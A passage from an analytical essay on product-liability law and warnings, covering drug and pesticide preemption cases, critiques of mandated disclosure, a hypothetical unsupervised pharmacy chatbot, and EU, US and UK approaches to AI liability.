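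On the second, the majority noted that Congress had expressly limited state requirements for medical devices in 1976 but had never done so for prescription drugs. Lawsuits also uncover hazards and encourage companies to disclose them, which helps the FDA because it has limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs. FDA approval therefore set a minimum standard, and states could demand more.

Alito replied that the FDA had known about the dangers of IV push since at least 1975 and had chosen to keep it. In his view, juries are badly placed to second-guess such decisions because they see the injured patient but not the patients the drug helped. He also noted that Wyeth had proposed new wording in 1988. Levine's own lawyers had once said this wording would have prevented the accident, but the FDA told Wyeth to keep the old text. Vermont's courts found that the proposed wording was different but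 no stronger, so the majority had a slightly better argument on the evidence.

In September 2009, six months after the decision, the FDA required a boxed warning about gangrene on injectable promethazine, the generic form of Phenergan. The agency could have acted without the lawsuit, but it had done little about the issue for years.

Other cases came out differently, depending on what Congress had written and how far the company controlled its own warning.

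| Case | What the agency had done | What decided the case | Claim against the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) | Approved a heart catheter after a full review | A statute bars states from adding to federal device requirements | Blocked |
| *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) | Approved a drug label | No such statute, and Wyeth could have strengthened the label | Allowed |
| *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) | Required generic labels to match the brand's | A generic manufacturer cannot change its label alone | Blocked |
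| *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019) | Rejected Merck's proposed fracture warning | Whether the FDA was fully informed and would have refused the warning that patients wanted | Returned to the lower courts |
| *Monsanto v. Durnell* (2026) | Approved a pesticide label without a cancer warning | A statute bars additional or different label requirements | Blocked |

*Riegel* also involved a doctor who departed from the label. He used a catheter in a type of artery the label advised against and inflated it to ten atmospheres, above its rated limit of eight, and it burst. The manufacturer escaped liability because the FDA had approved the catheter through its most demanding procedure. Most AI medical devices take the easier 510(k) route, and in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) the Court held that 510(k) clearance does not generally block injury claims against the manufacturer.

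*Albrecht* made *Levine*'s "clear evidence" test more precise. The manufacturer must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning, and that the FDA replied that it would not approve the warning. A company that did not tell the FDA about a danger cannot use the FDA's silence as a defence. A judge, not a jury, decides whether the manufacturer has met the test.

The rule on generics can make the outcome look arbitrary. In 2012 Katie Thomas reported in *The New York Times* on Debbie Schork, an Indiana woman who, like Levine, lost a hand after an injection of promethazine. A court dismissed Schork's claim because the drug she received was generic, and the company that sold it had no power over the warning.

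### What Monsanto v. Durnell changes

John Durnell used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because Monsanto had not warned of a cancer risk. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, Roundup's traditional ingredient, was not likely to cause cancer, but the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified it as probably carcinogenic.

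In *Monsanto Company v. Durnell* (2026), decided on June 25, the US Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Monsanto and sent the case back to the Missouri Court of Appeals. Federal pesticide law bars states from imposing label requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Monsanto could not change its approved label without the EPA's permission, so a verdict that demanded a cancer warning was an additional requirement. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, argued that the real federal requirement was the continuing ban on inadequate labels, which Missouri's law merely repeated.

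Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, concludes that the Supreme Court's decision closes off the main theory behind thousands of Roundup cases. Lawyers differ on how much further it goes. The law firm Wiley, in *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA’s Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026), reads it narrowly, as an application of the pesticide statute's own clause. Another firm, Dechert, stresses that the Court mentioned similar clauses for over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods.

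There is good reason to be cautious about the broader reading. The US Supreme Court observed in Levine's case that Congress expressly preserved product liability suits when it limited state requirements for over-the-counter drugs and cosmetics. Federal law still has no clause expressly overriding state requirements for prescription drugs, so Levine could probably win the same case today.

After *Durnell*, the way Congress drafts an AI approval law matters more. Suppose an agency approves the exact text of a model's warnings, forbids changes without permission, and enforces a clause like the one for pesticides. If the agency approved the warning "not for unsupervised use", an injured person could not then argue that the developer should have written a stronger one. This defence would be harder for a developer to use under the FRONTIER Act, which would not require approval of the wording in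 a developer's report.

The Court was not worried that an approved label might fall behind the science, given manufacturers' reporting duties, the EPA's monitoring and the public's right to petition the agency. That reasoning is less convincing for AI models, whose uses and known weaknesses can change considerably before an agency processes a petition.

### The case that warnings mainly move the bill

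American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make the best-known argument against relying on information of this kind. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) argues that disclosure rarely works because every step must succeed. Lawmakers must choose the right facts, companies must present them clearly, and readers must notice them, understand them and use them in a decision they may not want to make. Each disclosure also competes with all the others a person receives. Lawmakers still keep adding more because disclosure is cheap, offends few people and looks like action. It can therefore take the place of rules that would work better.

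There is strong evidence that few people shopping for software online read the licence agreement. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked visitors to software sellers' websites and found that only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened it.

Liability gives companies a reason to keep writing warnings that nobody reads. Suppose an extra line on a label has a one in 10,000 chance of defeating a claim as large as Levine's. It is then worth $740 to the company:

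$7.4 million ÷ 10,000 = $740

Adding the line costs the company almost nothing, and the company loses nothing when the line distracts readers from the rest of the label. As one would expect, drug labels list many side effects. In *A Quantitative Analysis of Adverse Events and "Overwarning" in Drug Labeling*, Duke, Friedlin and Ryan (2011) counted the side effects on 5,602 American drug labels. The average label listed about 70, and one listed 525.

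On this view, a caveat can serve the regulator and developer who write it without protecting the people it is meant to protect. The regulator can say it has acted and the developer has a defence, but the deployer carries on as before until an accident happens. Usage policies that forbid long lists of high-risk uses could easily have this effect, particularly if the developer never checks whether customers comply.

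The critique is weaker for deployers than for consumers, because a company that relies on a model for millions of decisions has good reason to read the model's terms. A warning that moves liability can still be useful, depending on who ends up with the liability and what they can do about it.

### When moving the bill changes conduct

Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar and later a federal judge, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. Levine's clinic could have given her the drug through a saline drip. If an adequate label had made the clinic liable for all the damages, other clinics would have had a stronger reason to use a drip, whether or not their staff read the label, because their insurers and lawyers would have told them about the liability.

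This raises s, the deployer's share of the loss, in the rule for heeding a caveat. It works only if the deployer can pay that share. Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a company with $500,000 takes too little care because it has no more to lose from a $10 million accident than from a $500,000 one.

Researchers have little direct evidence that liability changed prescribing after a particular warning. Studies of drug warnings rarely record which doctors faced a greater risk of a lawsuit, and a warning changes what doctors know and their legal position at the same time. Two studies of liability in general offer some indirect evidence.

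American soldiers on active duty cannot sue over their care in military hospitals. Frakes and Gruber (2019) found in *Defensive Medicine* that these hospitals spent about 5% less on treating patients who could not sue, with no measurable harm to their health. Doctors therefore respond to liability, but the study does not show that liability makes them heed warnings.

*Unintended Consequences of Products Liability* (Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues, 2014) found that doctors prescribed more drugs where state law made manufacturers more liable. The researchers' explanation is that doctors bear less of the liability when manufacturers bear more, and so take less care. Similarly, a law that made only AI developers liable might encourage deployers to ignore the conditions of an approval. But this is one study of overall drug use, and it would be unwise to base a liability system on it.

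### One harm under "not for unsupervised use"

In a hypothetical case, a small online pharmacy uses a general-purpose model to answer customers in its online chat. The government approved the model with the warning "not for unsupervised use", and the developer repeated the warning in its contract, but no pharmacist reviews the answers. A customer combines two medicines after receiving an answer that this is safe, and she suffers a serious bleed that costs her $2 million.

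Her claim against the pharmacy is strong, because the caveat is evidence that the pharmacy knew it should have had someone check. The pharmacy may reply that its chat window advised customers to consult a pharmacist, and a court could reduce her award if it thought she had been careless. But a customer asking a pharmacy's own assistant might reasonably have thought she was consulting a pharmacist.

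She would argue that the developer's caveat was too vague. "Supervised" could mean that a pharmacist reads each answer before it goes out, or that someone looks at a sample once a month. The Phenergan label had a similar weakness, since it described the danger without ruling out the method that caused it. She could also ask what the developer knew. A drug maker cannot watch an injection, but a developer that hosts its model may be able to see that a pharmacy is sending thousands of medical questions and passing on the answers within seconds.

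Suppose, in an example where all the figures are invented, a court puts 40% of the fault on the developer and 60% on the pharmacy, and the customer may collect the whole sum from either. The pharmacy could have paid $50,000 a year for a pharmacist's review, which would have lowered the yearly probability of this harm by three percentage points.

| Situation | Developer pays | Pharmacy pays | Customer bears | Yearly benefit of review to the pharmacy | Worth $50,000? |
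|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are liable | $0.8m | $1.2m | $0 | $36,000 | No |
| The pharmacy has promised to cover the developer's losses | $0 | $2.0m | $0 | $60,000 | Yes |
| Same promise, but the pharmacy has only $0.5m | $1.5m | $0.5m | $0 | $15,000 | No |
| Preemption blocks the claim against the developer | $0 | $2.0m | $0 | $60,000 | Yes |
| Preemption, and the pharmacy has only $0.5m | $0 | $0.5m | $1.5m | $15,000 | No |

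The promise in the second row is an indemnity, a common term in commercial contracts. It binds the pharmacy but not the customer, who can still sue the developer. The indemnity determines which company ultimately pays, and here it makes the review worthwhile. This is the best case for shifting liability, because the pharmacy can prevent the harm and afford to pay for it.

If the pharmacy has little money, the same promise is worth little. Without preemption, the developer must pay what the pharmacy can't, so it has a reason to ask in advance whether the pharmacy has a pharmacist and insurance. With preemption, the developer has no such reason, and the customer bears most of the harm. The caveat then protects the developer without making anyone more careful. In some states the pharmacy would owe only its own 60%, so the customer would be even worse off under preemption.

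The table assumes that the pharmacy has no insurance for the accident. If insurance covered the full loss at a fixed premium, the pharmacy would lose almost nothing in an accident and would have no financial reason to pay for a review. An insurer can restore that reason by charging more for unsupervised use or by refusing to cover it. The insurer would then in effect be enforcing the government's caveat, with the advantage that it deals with the pharmacy again at each renewal.

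Insurers may also refuse to cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. An exclusion makes a large deployer more careful, since its own money is at risk, but for a small one it mostly reduces what an injured customer can recover. A regulator that wanted liability to make companies heed its caveats could therefore require deployers in dangerous fields to carry insurance or prove that they can pay claims, as Utah does with Nolla Health.

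### The European rules from December 9, 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive limits how far a developer can protect itself with a warning. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was negligent. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove.

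When a court decides whether a product is defective, it considers the instructions and warnings, but also foreseeable misuse. Under the directive's preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and companies cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Companies therefore have much less to gain from over-warning.

If the pharmacy's customer lived in Germany, she could claim against the developer for a defective component. She could probably also claim against the pharmacy if it sold the assistant under its own name, because the directive treats an own-brand seller as a manufacturer. No contract between the two companies could exclude her rights. The warning "Not for unsupervised use" would still help the developer, but less if the developer knew that many customers ignored it.

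The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial losses or discrimination, so a job applicant whom a model wrongly rejects could not use it. It also exempts free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into its own product can be liable for the result. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but announced in 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal.

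### American and British proposals

American courts have not settled whether AI software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, to the extent that they concerned the design of its app rather than ideas expressed in it. Under a California law in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

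Two Senate bills from 2025 would divide liability in nearly opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue developers under federal law for defective design and inadequate warnings. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially changed the system or intentionally used it contrary to its intended use. Running the pharmacy's assistant without review might count as such misuse. The bill would also restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability to deployers.

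Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect a developer from many civil claims when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used its model to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card and the model's design specifications. This resembles the learned intermediary doctrine, but the developer would be protected for publishing the documents, whether or not professionals read them. The act probably would not protect the developer in the pharmacy case, because no professional took part in the conversation.

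The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, considers English law flexible enough to deal with harm from AI. A&O Shearman, a law firm, reports that the taskforce expects contracts to be the main way of allocating liability, with negligence law applying where no contract does so. This suits large companies that can negotiate with each other, but a small deployer may have to accept whatever terms the developer offers. The government recognised in 2024 that businesses using AI could be "on the hook" for risks they cannot fully understand or mitigate, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI adoption linked to risk understanding and regulation*.

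Two parliamentary committees now want developers to take more responsibility. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) argues that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to identify risks. The committee wants responsibility to rest with those best able to prevent harm. Its 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for developers, not just deployers (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*).

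*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18 by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists inadequate liability and redress among ten critical gaps in the UK's framework. It suggests that the country may need a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm and a framework of digital rights that gives people protections and remedies. The committee sees these as parts of a wider strategy, because each approach has limits on its own.

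Both committees are right that a small deployer often cannot find a flaw inside a model. But only the pharmacy could have had a pharmacist check the answers, and it would have less reason to do so if the duty fell on the developer alone. A better division would make developers liable for flaws they could have found and for conditions too vague to follow, and deployers liable for ignoring conditions they understood and could afford to meet.
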